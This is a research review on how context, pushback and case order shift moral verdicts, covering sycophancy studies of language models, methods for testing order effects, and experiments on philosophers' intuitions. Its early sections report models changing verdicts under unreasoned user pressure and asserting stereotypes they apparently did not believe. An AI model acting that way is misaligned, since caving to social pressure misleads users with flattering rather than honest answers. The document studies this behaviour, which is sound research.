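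The gap between these figures and the debate results could come from differences in the questions as well as from persuasion. Political reading is also not a neutral control, because half of the texts leaned conservative and half progressive, and models' stated views tended to shift toward the leaning of the text they read.

To find out what moved the models, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most closely related to each survey question. Grok 4's views shifted in 90% of the tested cases after it read conservative texts, and they still shifted when 200 sentences were removed. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than its specific information. However, a text of 80,000 words has roughly 4,000 sentences, so the remaining ones could easily make the same case.

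### What one flip rate hides

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, provide the matched control that the debate experiment lacks. They gave eleven models 240 short accounts of everyday acts and asked whether each act was wrong or acceptable. They then replayed the model's own answer, added one line of pushback from the user, and asked for a final answer. The control left out only the pushback, so the difference between the two is the effect of that line. The table shows this effect on the share of changed verdicts, both when the user states the opposite opinion and when the user only disputes the answer.

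| Model | "I'm fairly confident this was wrong" (or "acceptable") | "I don't think your answer is right" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

The rankings of ten of the models under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated, so a single sycophancy score depends on which kind a researcher uses. Two models barely changed their answers. Claude Opus 5 showed no effect even on cases where it was unsure, and GPT-6 Astra changed its first answer in only 2 of 24,000 replays.

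Huang and Zhang also measured the model's uncertainty by asking each question 21 times beforehand and counting how often it gave its less common answer. Pushback changed verdicts about 40 percentage points more often on the uncertain cases than on those where all 21 answers agreed. When Sonnet 5 was given an opposing opinion, it changed its verdict 91.7 points more often than in the control on its ten most uncertain cases, and 17.5 points more often on its unanimous ones. This matches the earlier point about log-odds, that the same push changes more verdicts near the boundary.

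Unanimous cases were so numerous that they still contributed about half of the total effect in the three models most swayed by user opinions. In one such case, a narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 called this acceptable all 21 times, then called it wrong after the user said they were fairly confident it was wrong. The user gave no reason, so the change is a clear example of social pressure.

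A changed answer can also be a correction. In the arithmetic questions that Huang and Zhang used as a comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers much more often than correct ones, because the pushback led it to redo the calculation. Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers more often when the user stated an opposing opinion. A plain flip rate would count both as sycophancy. Corrections are harder to identify in moral dilemmas, which usually have no agreed answer.

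### The pull of an earlier answer

A model's earlier answer stays in the conversation and mostly works against drift. Huang and Zhang tested this on cases where they could plant the model's less common verdict as its earlier answer. A model that ignored the planted verdict would have switched back to its usual one 79% of the time. The table shows how often the models actually switched back when the user applied no pressure.

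| Text of the earlier answer | Switched to the usual verdict |
|---|---|
| None taken into account (calculated) | 79% |
| Verdict only | 42% |
| Verdict with a short rationale | 31% |
| Verdict with a rationale twice as long | 29% |
| The model's own natural answer | 33% |

Models often stick with an answer they would rarely have given in a fresh session. An early verdict that arose partly by chance can persist, so two users who ask the same question could get different but stable advice.

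Adding a rationale did much less to protect a verdict against pushback. When the planted verdict was the model's usual one, the rationale reduced the effect of an opposing opinion by only 3.1 points on average. Filler text that claimed careful thought but gave no argument provided much of the same protection, which suggests that the length and form of the answer matter more than its reasons.

Some models are also much more likely to adopt a position when it is presented as their own previous answer. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, eight models judged 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale, and the researchers then inserted into the prompt a position that the model had not preferred. When this position was presented as the model's own previous answer, GPT-4o adopted it in 90% of trials, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 80% and Qwen 2.5 in 100%. When it was presented only as a position that some people found reasonable,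 the rates were 29%, 36% and 47%. The other five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, adopted the supposed previous answer in only 12–42% of trials.

Adopted positions were also fairly easy to undo. After one argument for the original view, seven of the eight models kept the planted position in 26–47% of the trials where they had adopted it. The researchers emphasise how many positions survived, but these models abandoned the planted position in most of those trials.

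In the same work, models moved towards nearby positions but largely refused to adopt distant ones. If a model treats each position it accepts as its new starting point, a user could lead it further in small steps over a long conversation than with a single argument. The researchers didn't test a series of steps, so this is a conjecture.

### Does resistance wear down?

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models under sustained pressure. A simulated user challenged each model with a new argument or appeal every turn, for up to 25 turns. In 100 conversations per model, the user took a stereotype for granted, and the researchers counted a collapse when the model asserted the stereotype as a general truth. The last two columns give the average chance of a collapse per challenge, calculated from the published rates.

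| Model | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 | Chance per challenge, turns 2–5 | Chance per challenge, turns 6–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 62% | 12% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30% | 55% | 9% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9% | 21% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 20% | 0% | 1% |

Tang and colleagues stress that short tests underestimate sycophancy. The totals support this, but for three of the four models, later challenges were each less likely to succeed than early ones. Longer conversations gave the user more attempts without making the model easier to move. Because the easily moved cases drop out first, this pattern doesn't prove that resistance stays constant within one conversation. The exception was GPT-5.6 Terra, whose collapses all came after turn 5.

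The kind of pressure also mattered. On false factual claims, DeepSeek collapsed by turn 5 in 50% of conversations when the simulated user adapted to its replies, and in 20% when the user followed a fixed script. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them, compared with 21.6% for plain pushback. When models gave in on a stereotype, their reasoning still contained the correct position in 65–89% of cases, depending on the model, so in those cases they had apparently not been persuaded. Unlike most dilemmas, these test cases have a clear right answer. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own.

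### Long conversations without pressure

The cleanest way to test whether accumulated text changes a model's verdict is to ask about a dilemma, continue with a long neutral conversation, and ask again. A search found no such experiment on moral dilemmas, though one may exist. Several studies from 2026 come close.

*VALUEFLOW* (2026) asked 100 questions about values in one conversation, in random order, without anyone arguing with the model. At the first turn, the researchers instructed the model to express a value strongly or to reject it. The effect of this instruction faded over the conversation, and for benevolence the answers drifted back towards neutral under both instructions. Because this drift was the fading of an instruction, it is weak evidence of whether a model's default views would drift.

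In *Model vs. User* (2026), a model's expressed values changed over the conversation even when nobody had steered it. The model expressed them strongly in its first reply and more mildly later, in line with the values the user expressed. The change came partly from the user, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of conversation length.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) had models play characters with assigned values who talked to one another repeatedly. With GPT-4o, only 1.9% of characters drifted by a strict criterion and 0.8% by a lenient one. The paper measured drift by comparing each character's first two conversations with its complete history, so a shift that happened immediately would not count. The complete history also includes those first two conversations, which makes later changes look smaller. Many characters assigned moderate values ended up with more traditional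 or security-minded ones.

The subject of a conversation also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far three models' internal states moved from those of their usual assistant character. The states drifted most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy and generally stayed stable during coding, which suggests that length alone doesn't cause the drift. Conversations about moral dilemmas may be especially prone to it because they are philosophical, but the paper measured internal states, not verdicts.

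Upsetting stories can affect a model's moral judgment even when they contain no request. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, had models read long stories about bullying, betrayal and injustice before a standard test of moral judgment. Average accuracy fell by 12% to 31%, depending on the model. Some of the drop could come from the length of the text, since these figures compare performance before and after the stories. But first-person stories had a stronger effect than third-person ones, which suggests that length isn't the only cause.

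### How much of this is an order effect?

These experiments compared verdicts with and without earlier text, or at the start and end of a conversation. None compared the same cases in two orders, so none of the drift they measured counts as a case-order effect. The shifts Geng and colleagues found are context effects mixed with chance variation. The pushback effects Huang and Zhang found are also context effects, because their control removed a line instead of moving it, but they are mostly free of chance variation. *VALUEFLOW* randomizes the order of its questions, which averages out the effects of particular sequences, so it can show fading over time but not whether one question changes the answer to the next.

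Part of the drift could be an order effect, since a model may respond differently to the same messages in another order. The best available evidence on the size of this effect is the experiment by Tennant and colleagues, where swapping the two arguments changed the probability of a recommendation by at most about 12 percentage points. That is much less than the 55% of answers that GPT-5 changed in debate. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differed, and because the first figure is an average shift while the second counts changes in either direction. It suggests that persuasion and pressure matter more than order in long arguments, but it provides no estimate for a long series of unrelated dilemmas.

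## How should a test for order effects be designed?

The simplest test presents Switch before Push in half of the conversations and Push before Switch in the other half, with a new session for each conversation and a verdict after each case. This can show that the verdict on Switch depends on its position in the conversation, but not why. Putting Push first adds about a hundred words, a killing, a "no" verdict and a case that closely resembles Switch, and any of these could change the verdict on Switch.

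Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how easily researchers can attribute a changed answer to the wrong part of an edit. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, it changed its answer in 14.1%. So the gender swap had little or no effect beyond that of any small edit. They then rechecked an earlier study of medical decisions against the same kind of baseline, and only 5 of 120 comparisons were statistically significant. However, they did find gender bias with the same method when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

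### Six versions of one question

An order test needs a baseline that matches the added text. The table lists six things that can come before Switch, with invented approval rates.

| What comes before Switch | Approval of Switch | What this version adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | The verdict on the case alone |
| A neutral story as long as Push | 88% | Extra text |
| An unrelated dilemma, with "no" written in | 80% | A dilemma and a negative verdict |
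| Push, with "no" written in | 59% | A case that resembles Switch |
| Push, with "yes" written in | 89% | The opposite verdict on the same case |
| Push, with the model's own verdict | 62% | The sequence as it would occur in use |

In these figures, Push with a "no" lowers approval by 31 points and an unrelated dilemma with the same verdict lowers it by 10, so 21 points are specific to Push. If the unrelated dilemma also involves a death, the comparison removes any general severity that comes from considering a killing. A dilemma about a broken promise would not remove it.

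When the model gives one-word verdicts, the last row can be calculated from the two above it, because a "no" is the same text whoever wrote it. If the model answers "no" to Push 90% of the time, its approval of Switch after its own verdicts should be 0.9 × 59% + 0.1 × 89% = 62%. If the measured rate differs from this by more than chance allows, the software is probably sending something other than what the researcher thinks. When the model writes out its reasons, or the provider carries hidden reasoning over from one turn to the next, the text does differ, so the last row needs its own runs.

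The researcher then does the same for Push, with Switch before it, and repeats every prompt with each option order. Varying option order separately for the two questions helps distinguish a model that picks the last option again from one that carries over its verdict. If Push ends with "yes or no" and Switch with "no or yes", the first model will give the opposite word and the second will repeat the word. This makes 40 prompts for each pair of cases. The researcher should report the results for each option order alongside the average, since the average may match neither.

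### New wordings and new cases

The training data of any current model include many copies of the trolley problem, along with papers on how people answer it and on the order effect itself. A model may therefore answer Switch by recalling a famous answer, and it could even reproduce the human order effect from descriptions of it.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested how familiar wording affects moral ratings. They took 30 short descriptions of acts from a set on which GPT-3.5's ratings had matched people's almost perfectly, and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning. For example, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. The model could have treated the one-letter change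 as a typing error, but its rating also hardly changed (from −3.47 to −3.28) when the victim of a closing lift door was an elderly mosquito instead of an elderly neighbour. People's average rating for that pair rose from −2.36 to 1.22.

To make a familiar case harder for a model to recognise, a researcher can keep its structure and change its story. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), which describes software for giving psychological tests to models, includes a version of the trolley problem set in an airplane crash. The model may still recognise the original, which the researcher can check by asking it in a separate session what the case resembles. Researchers can also use recent material. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Reddit posts from the first three months of 2025 to reduce overlap with training data, but developers may train later models on the same posts. It is safer to write new cases and keep them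 off the web until data collection is finished.

The trolley cases are still worth including. If a model shows an order effect on them but not on new cases that have the same structure and get similar approval when judged alone, recall is a likely explanation.

Each case should also come in several wordings, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. Researchers often have a language model write these, and people then need to check them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers read 100 of the altered posts, and the reviewers found that all of them kept the original conflict and 94% passed every check. The model that wrote the alterations was not one of the judges, because models may favour text they wrote themselves.

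### A worked example

Suppose a model approves of Switch in 90 of 100 runs when it comes first, and in 62 of 100 when it follows Push. The effect is 28 percentage points. For two groups of independent runs, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10/100 + 0.62 × 0.38/100) = 0.057.

The 95% interval is 28 ± 1.96 × 5.7, or about 17 to 39 points. Approval falls by 1.7 in log-odds, which is better for comparison with any shift in Push because Push's approval rate starts much nearer to zero.

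Some studies instead pair each run in one order with a run in the other and count how often the verdict flips. But some of those flips happen by chance, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If the approval probability is 0.7 in both orders, two independent answers disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. In the worked example, the two orders disagree in 0.90 × 0.38 + 0.10 × 0.62 = 40% of pairs. So a model whose approval rate shifts by 28 points can flip slightly less often than a model unaffected by order.

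Subtracting the chance rate from the flip rate helps only partly. Two runs with Switch first disagree 18% of the time, and two runs with Switch second disagree 47% of the time, so the average chance rate is 33%. Subtracting it leaves an excess of about 8 points due to order. This excess always equals the square of the difference in approval (0.28² = 0.078), so a real shift of 10 points would add just one point to the flip rate. The raw flip rate therefore overstates the effect, the corrected one makes it look small, and neither gives its direction. The difference between the two approval rates gives both the size and the direction of the effect.

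Any study that counts flips also needs runs that repeat the same input unchanged. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that reordering the options of multiple-choice questions changed a closed model's answer about as often as asking again in the same order. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that trivial edits to the Reddit posts in their study, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. That is within the 4–13% rate at which the same models' verdicts changed when the post stayed the same.

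### What temperature 0 hides

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the flips but not the uncertainty behind them. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the model still gives the other answers some probability. In the worked example, 0.90 and 0.62 are both above one half, so a model limited to one word would answer "yes" in both orders at temperature 0, and the test would miss the 28-point effect. If Push had instead lowered approval from 0.52 to 0.48, the 4-point effect would appear as a complete reversal.

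When a model reasons before answering, temperature 0 also selects just one of the many chains of reasoning it could have produced. Results can still vary widely between runs. Messing cites work in which differences in computing infrastructure alone shifted results by up to nine percentage points at temperature 0.

Sampling at an ordinary temperature avoids this, but it takes many runs. Huang and Zhang note that even 21 identical answers in a row are compatible with the other answer having a probability of up to 13%.

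### Why many runs can't replace many cases

An experiment on 100 people samples 100 different judges, so its interval can be used to draw conclusions about other people, but 100 runs of one model sample the same judge each time. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that runs share their weights and training history, so treating them as separate participants makes intervals too narrow. The interval of 17 to 39 points covers only further runs of the same model on the same two prompts. With 10,000 runs per order, it would shrink to between 27 and 29 points, but the researcher would know no more about other dilemmas.

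Suppose a model's order effect varies across pairs of cases with a standard deviation of 20 points, and approval is around 70%. The table shows the margin of error for the average effect when a researcher spreads 2,000 runs per order over different numbers of pairs.

| Pairs of cases | Runs per pair and order | True margin of error | Margin if all runs count as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | ±39 points | ±3 points |
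| 10 | 200 | ±13 points | ±3 points |
| 40 | 50 | ±7 points | ±3 points |
| 200 | 10 | ±4 points | ±3 points |

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, the later version of his work on the yes-no bias, Huang (2026) made 1.35 million calls to ten models. He based the margins of error on at most 18 dilemmas, because the calls only made the estimate for each dilemma steadier. He calculated the margins with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws dilemmas at random from the set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of the results gives the margin of error.

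A mixed-effects model does the same job with a formula and also describes how the cases differ. For one of the two cases in each pair, say the one in Switch's role, it can be written as

log-odds of approval = a + uᵢ + (b + vᵢ) × x,

where x is 0 when case i comes first and 1 when it comes second. The number a is the average log-odds of approval in first place, and uᵢ is how far case i lies from that average. The average order effect is b, and vᵢ is how far the effect for case i departs from it. The model treats the uᵢ and vᵢ as draws from bell curves and estimates how wide the curves are. Cases with little data get pulled towards the average, which keeps one odd case from dominating.

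The spread of vᵢ is as informative as b. If b is −0.8 and vᵢ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, coming second lowers approval in about 79% of cases and raises it in the rest. Leaving vᵢ out of the model amounts to assuming that order affects every case equally, and usually makes the interval for b too narrow.

Treating cases this way assumes that the researcher cares about more than the cases in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, the American standards agency, applies mixed-effects models to ordinary AI benchmarks. The agency's summary, *New Report*, separates a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which has the larger margin of error. A researcher who only wants to know whether Push affects Switch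 in one model can use the simple interval. A claim about moral dilemmas in general needs the larger interval, and its reliability depends on how typical the test cases are.

To test for asymmetry, a researcher should estimate a separate b for each role and put an interval around the difference. A significant shift in the Switch-like cases and a non-significant one in the Push-like cases do not show that only the first kind moves, because the second shift could be nearly as large but estimated less precisely. The researcher should assign the roles before collecting the data, since choosing them afterwards, based on which case moved, would make noise look like an asymmetry.

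With 40 prompts per pair and several models, a researcher could make hundreds of comparisons, and about one in twenty would look significant by chance. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends naming a few main comparisons in advance and correcting for their number with Holm's method. With three comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05, and the researcher stops at the first one that fails. Huang and Zhang chose their nine main tests after a first look at the data, which Holm's method can't correct for. They then repeated the central comparison on 80 fresh items with reworded prompts, and the result held.

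### Refusals and free-text answers

A refusal can be mistaken for a verdict in the results. Suppose the 100 runs after Push in the worked example contain 62 approvals, 8 disapprovals and 30 refusals, and the runs with Switch first contain no refusals. Counting refusals as failures to approve gives the 28-point effect. If they are left out, the approval rate is 62 of 70, or 89%, and the effect almost disappears. Perhaps the model refused to discuss Push and then kept refusing, which would be an order effect on its willingness to answer rather than on its view of the lever.

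Whether the model answers and what it answers therefore need separate analyses. The approval rate after Push could range from 62%, if none of the 30 refusals concealed approval, to 92%, if all of them did. Huang and Zhang ran this kind of worst-case check on their invalid replies, and their main yes/no and multiple-choice results kept the same direction. Rerunning a prompt until the model answers isn't a solution, because it drops the refusals without recording them.

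Himmelreich's *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* sorts replies into "yes", "no", refusals, and discussions without a clear answer. GPT-4o seldom answered "yes" to the original Switch prompt, but this doesn't mean that it objects to pulling the lever, because only 17% of its replies were "no" and 69% were neither "yes" nor "no".

Letting the model answer in its own words avoids forcing a choice, but the text must then be turned into a verdict, usually by a second model. This scoring model should see only the reply to be scored, in random order and without the preceding case, or it may introduce its own order effect. Replies such as "the same applies here" make no sense without the preceding case, so it helps to have the model being tested end with a line that states its verdict in full, as Huang and Zhang did.

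Scoring reliability depends on the categories. Huang's scoring models only had to identify which of two actions a reply chose, if either, and scorers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, two people sorted 100 free-text replies into five verdicts and agreed on only 66.1%. They agreed on 88.7% when the question was whether the poster was at fault. In a test of whether chatbot replies were safe, Messing found that disagreement between three scoring models over particular replies accounted for 44% of the variation in scores, while the wording of the scoring prompt accounted for 4%.

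Random scoring errors make an order effect look smaller. If the scorer gets 5% of verdicts wrong in both orders, a true difference of 28 points will look like 25. Errors that are more common in one order than the other can create a false effect, so people should check a sample of replies from each order. A second scoring model from another developer also helps. In Messing's safety test, using three scoring models and three prompt wordings cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each. Adding two more wordings and running everything eight times cut it by only another 3%, at about thirteen times the cost.

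### What to report

The report should include enough detail for someone else to rebuild each conversation. This means giving the exact text of the cases, questions, option orders and system prompt, and stating whether the verdicts came one at a time and whether the earlier verdict was the model's own. The report should also give the model version, temperature, reasoning setting and dates. Himmelreich saw one model's answers shift within nine days and recommends also recording the system fingerprint, a code OpenAI returns with each reply that identifies its server configuration. Running both orders in random sequence over the same hours keeps such shifts from being mistaken for an order effect.

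Researchers should report how many cases, wordings and runs they used, who wrote the cases, and whether the cases had already been published. For the main result, they should give the approval rate for each case when it is shown alone, in each position in the sequence, and after the control texts. They should give the effect in percentage points and in log-odds, with an uncertainty interval based on the number of cases, and show how much the effect varies across cases. They should also state which main comparisons they chose before seeing the data and which they chose after, and list the other comparisons they tried.

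The report should give the counts of "yes", "no", unclear replies and refusals for every prompt, and the agreement between scorers. Readers who disagree about how to treat refusals can then use the counts to recalculate the effect.

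## Does order sensitivity show that moral philosophers lack expertise?

Most participants in the order experiments were students or other lay people. Moral philosophers might do better, and it matters whether they do, because they use verdicts on cases as evidence. For example, many have defended the Doctrine of Double Effect, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. The doctrine explains why pushing someone off the footbridge seems wrong and pulling the lever doesn't.

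Thomson challenged the doctrine with the Loop case, in which the side track curves back towards the five people, so the trolley would still kill them if the body of the one person on the side track didn't stop it. Diverting the trolley uses that person's death as a means, yet many people find it permissible. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, describes such a verdict as an independent check on the principle. The check works only if the verdict is trustworthy, which seems doubtful if it depends on which case someone read a minute earlier.

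Philosophers call these verdicts intuitions, meaning that people don't infer them from other beliefs. The expertise defence holds that lay people's unstable intuitions don't discredit those of philosophers, because philosophical training makes intuitions more reliable. Rini's *How not to test for philosophical expertise* cites a comparison with mathematics, where ordinary people's poor intuitions about infinite series don't lead anyone to distrust mathematicians.

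*Moral intuitions* (Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, 2013) points out that the defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are better than lay people's, not merely different. The philosopher Jonathan Weinberg and his colleagues doubt that they are better, because experts in many other fields train with quick, clear feedback on their mistakes, while a philosopher who misjudges a trolley case gets no such feedback.

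### Philosophers in the order experiment

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, varied the order of paired cases shown to people with a graduate degree in philosophy, academics from other fields, and people without an advanced degree. Some pairs resembled Push and Switch, while others concerned moral luck, such as drunk driving that does or doesn't kill someone, or the difference between acting and failing to act, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and not offering them yours. Order effects were similar in size across all three groups. Among philosophers, 73% gave the Push-like and Switch-like cases the same rating when the Push-like case came first, and 54% when it came second.

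At the end, the participants said whether using one person's death as a means of saving several is better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of Double Effect by answering "worse" if they had seen the Switch-like case first, compared with 46% if they had seen the Push-like case first. When the moral luck cases also came in an order that favoured the same answer, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among philosophers with a doctorate who specialised or claimed competence in ethics, they were 62% and 29%.

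Non-philosophers' answers to this question didn't vary with the order of the cases in this way. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them didn't see the connection between the principle and the cases. He concludes that the order influenced some philosophers' verdicts, and that they then chose a principle to justify them. As a commenter on his article objected, fitting principles to verdicts is a respectable method in ethics. But the method assumes that the verdicts carry information about morality, which the order of two cases doesn't.

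### More time, more familiarity, the same effect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman repeated the experiment in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, this time giving philosophers a better chance to do well. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and either Push or Drop. In Drop, a lever drops the person into the trolley's path. Half of the participants were also told to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before answering. This half spent about twice as long on each case as the other participants.

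The table shows the average ratings for all participants, from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad").

| Case | Judged first | Judged second | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

Judgments of each case shifted towards those of the case before it. The shift for Push was small, and experiments with one or two hundred participants would usually miss an effect of that size. The asymmetry in the earlier trolley experiments may therefore be a difference in the size of the shift.

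People told to reflect were less likely to rate the two cases equally (39% did, compared with 54% of those not told to reflect), but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that the instruction reduced the order effect. The next table shows how often each group gave both cases the same rating. The last row is a rough calculation from the published totals.

| Group | Switch first | Push or Drop first | Shift |
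|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% | 30 points |
| Other philosophers | 42% | 52% | 10 points |
| Academics in other subjects | about 33% | about 60% | about 27 points |

Philosophers as a whole shifted by about 14 points, half as much as other academics. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the experiment doesn't rule out that philosophers are somewhat steadier on this measure. However, philosophers who don't specialise in ethics shifted less than those who do, the reverse of what the expertise defence predicts. That gap could also be due to chance (p = 0.06), especially since Schwitzgebel and Cushman made many such comparisons. Order affected philosophers' average rating of Switch as much as everyone else's.

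Familiarity with the dilemmas didn't reduce the order effect either. Of the philosophers, 77% said they already knew about trolley problems and the Doctrine of Double Effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on them before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed a smaller order effect than the other philosophers, and if anything their effects were larger.

The later experiment did not clearly reproduce the earlier finding about principles. In it, 59% of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of Double Effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two experiments differed in several ways, and only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original, too few for a proper comparison. There is therefore strong evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts on cases, but mixed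 evidence that it affects the principles they hold.

### Other influences on philosophers

The same participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when they described the same outcomes as deaths. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%.

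Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that people's choices moved towards an even split when they had just seen a similar problem in the opposite wording. A defender could say that the two wordings differ in meaning, since "200 people will be saved" may suggest that at least 200 will be. But if that were the whole explanation, seeing an earlier problem shouldn't have changed people's choices.

Adding options to a dilemma can also change how people judge the existing ones. The philosopher Peter Unger predicted that people would stop condemning the push if the Push case included other, irrelevant options. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* tested this on lay people and moral philosophers, and the extra options raised ratings of pushing overall.

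*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, by Horvath and Wiegmann, tested philosophers and lay people for five known biases. In one case, a man on a pier can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that diverts it, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants were asked whether he should make the noise, "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. The choice of wording significantly affected lay people's answers but not philosophers'. Of the five tests, only the disaster problem showed a significant effect on philosophers.

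That looks like a partial advantage for philosophers, but a fragile one. Across all five cases, the difference between the groups wasn't significant. Wiegmann also acknowledged in a discussion of the results that the effect of the shark wording on lay people would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests, although he expects it to replicate.

Some evidence against philosophers' expertise has also failed to replicate. Tobia and colleagues asked 49 philosophers whether it was permissible to divert the trolley. When the question was about "you", 89% said yes, compared with 64% when it was about "John". Undergraduates in an earlier experiment had shown the opposite tendency. Horvath and Wiegmann used a larger sample and found no such effect in either group, and they think it is probably not real. It is hard to recruit many professional philosophers for an experiment, and small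 samples can produce false positives.

### The sceptical argument

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave the best-known argument from these effects to scepticism. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets it out in steps and amends it, because she thinks the existence of an effect is not enough to support the conclusion. The amended argument, applied to philosophers and the order of cases, runs roughly as follows.

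1. If a different order would be quite likely to change a verdict, the verdict is unreliable.
2. A different order would be quite likely to change many of the verdicts that philosophers reach on dilemmas.
3. Philosophers can't tell which of their verdicts these are.
4. So philosophers shouldn't treat their verdicts on dilemmas as evidence unless something else supports them.

The first premise seems right as long as order makes no moral difference. In that case, if someone would call pulling the lever permissible in one order and wrong in the other, one of the two verdicts must be mistaken. Order could reasonably affect a verdict if the first case taught people something about the second. A student who has just read Push may notice for the first time that pulling the lever also kills someone. But most of the philosophers already knew the cases, so they probably learned little from reading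 them again.

### How many verdicts would flip?

The argument is weaker at its second premise, which depends on numbers. Demaree-Cotton uses the difference between two groups to estimate the chance that a verdict would change if the order were reversed. In one experiment about selling a faulty car, 88% of people who judged the stranger's case first thought it worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger, compared with 66% of those who judged the friend's case first. She infers that 22% of verdicts would have been different in the other order. By the same method, order determined whether the Push-like and Switch-like cases got equal ratings from about 19% of philosophers in the 2012 experiment and about 30% of ethics specialists in 2015.

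The chance of *error* is lower still, because a verdict that flips is wrong in only one of the two orders. If both orders are equally common, order alone makes the verdicts in these comparisons wrong about 10% and 15% of the time. Demaree-Cotton quotes Sinnott-Armstrong as saying that a belief isn't justified if it is reasonable to put its chance of error as high as 45%, which is far above both figures.

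One sceptical reply is that Demaree-Cotton's method gives only a minimum estimate of how many people framing affects, since people whose judgments would change in opposite directions cancel out when two groups are compared. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore gave the same people more than one framing. They report that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

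Errors also add up. If a theory rests on five verdicts, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are right is only 59% (0.9⁵). Order is one of several influences on moral judgment, and if different influences affect different people, few philosophers may be immune to all of them.

*Reliable but not home free?* (2016) adds that framing can change how strong an intuition is even when the verdict stays the same. Philosophers who weigh a verdict against a theory need to know how much weight the verdict deserves. The small shift in ratings of Push would never appear as a change of verdict, but it could still affect how much weight they give it.

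These answers make the second premise more plausible, but they don't establish it for moral verdicts in general, because researchers have mostly chosen cases on which people feel torn. Nobody would expect order to change a philosopher's verdict on torturing someone for fun. A chain of five verdicts is only as weak as this suggests if all five are about hard cases.

### Do philosophers know which verdicts to distrust?

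Rini focuses on the third premise. She finds it odd that order affected philosophers at all, since someone who has taught the trolley problem for years should simply repeat their usual answer. She considers four explanations for the effect.

| Why a philosopher didn't give a usual answer | What the 2015 experiment adds |
|---|---|
| They weren't really experts | 94% reported a doctorate in philosophy, and specialists in ethics did no better |
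| They read the cases carelessly | A forced delay and about twice the reading time didn't reduce the effect |
| They had never formed an opinion | Only 40% claimed a stable opinion, but the effect was no smaller among them |
| Their opinions change over time | The results fit this explanation best |

Rini wrote about the 2012 experiment, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed the later one partly to answer such objections. Her point about unformed opinions still has some merit. In a survey that offered a range of answers, only 47.9% of professional philosophers gave a definite answer about whether to divert the trolley. The others chose answers such as "leaning towards" one side. A forced rating may show which way these philosophers lean at that moment, but they would not base a theory on it.

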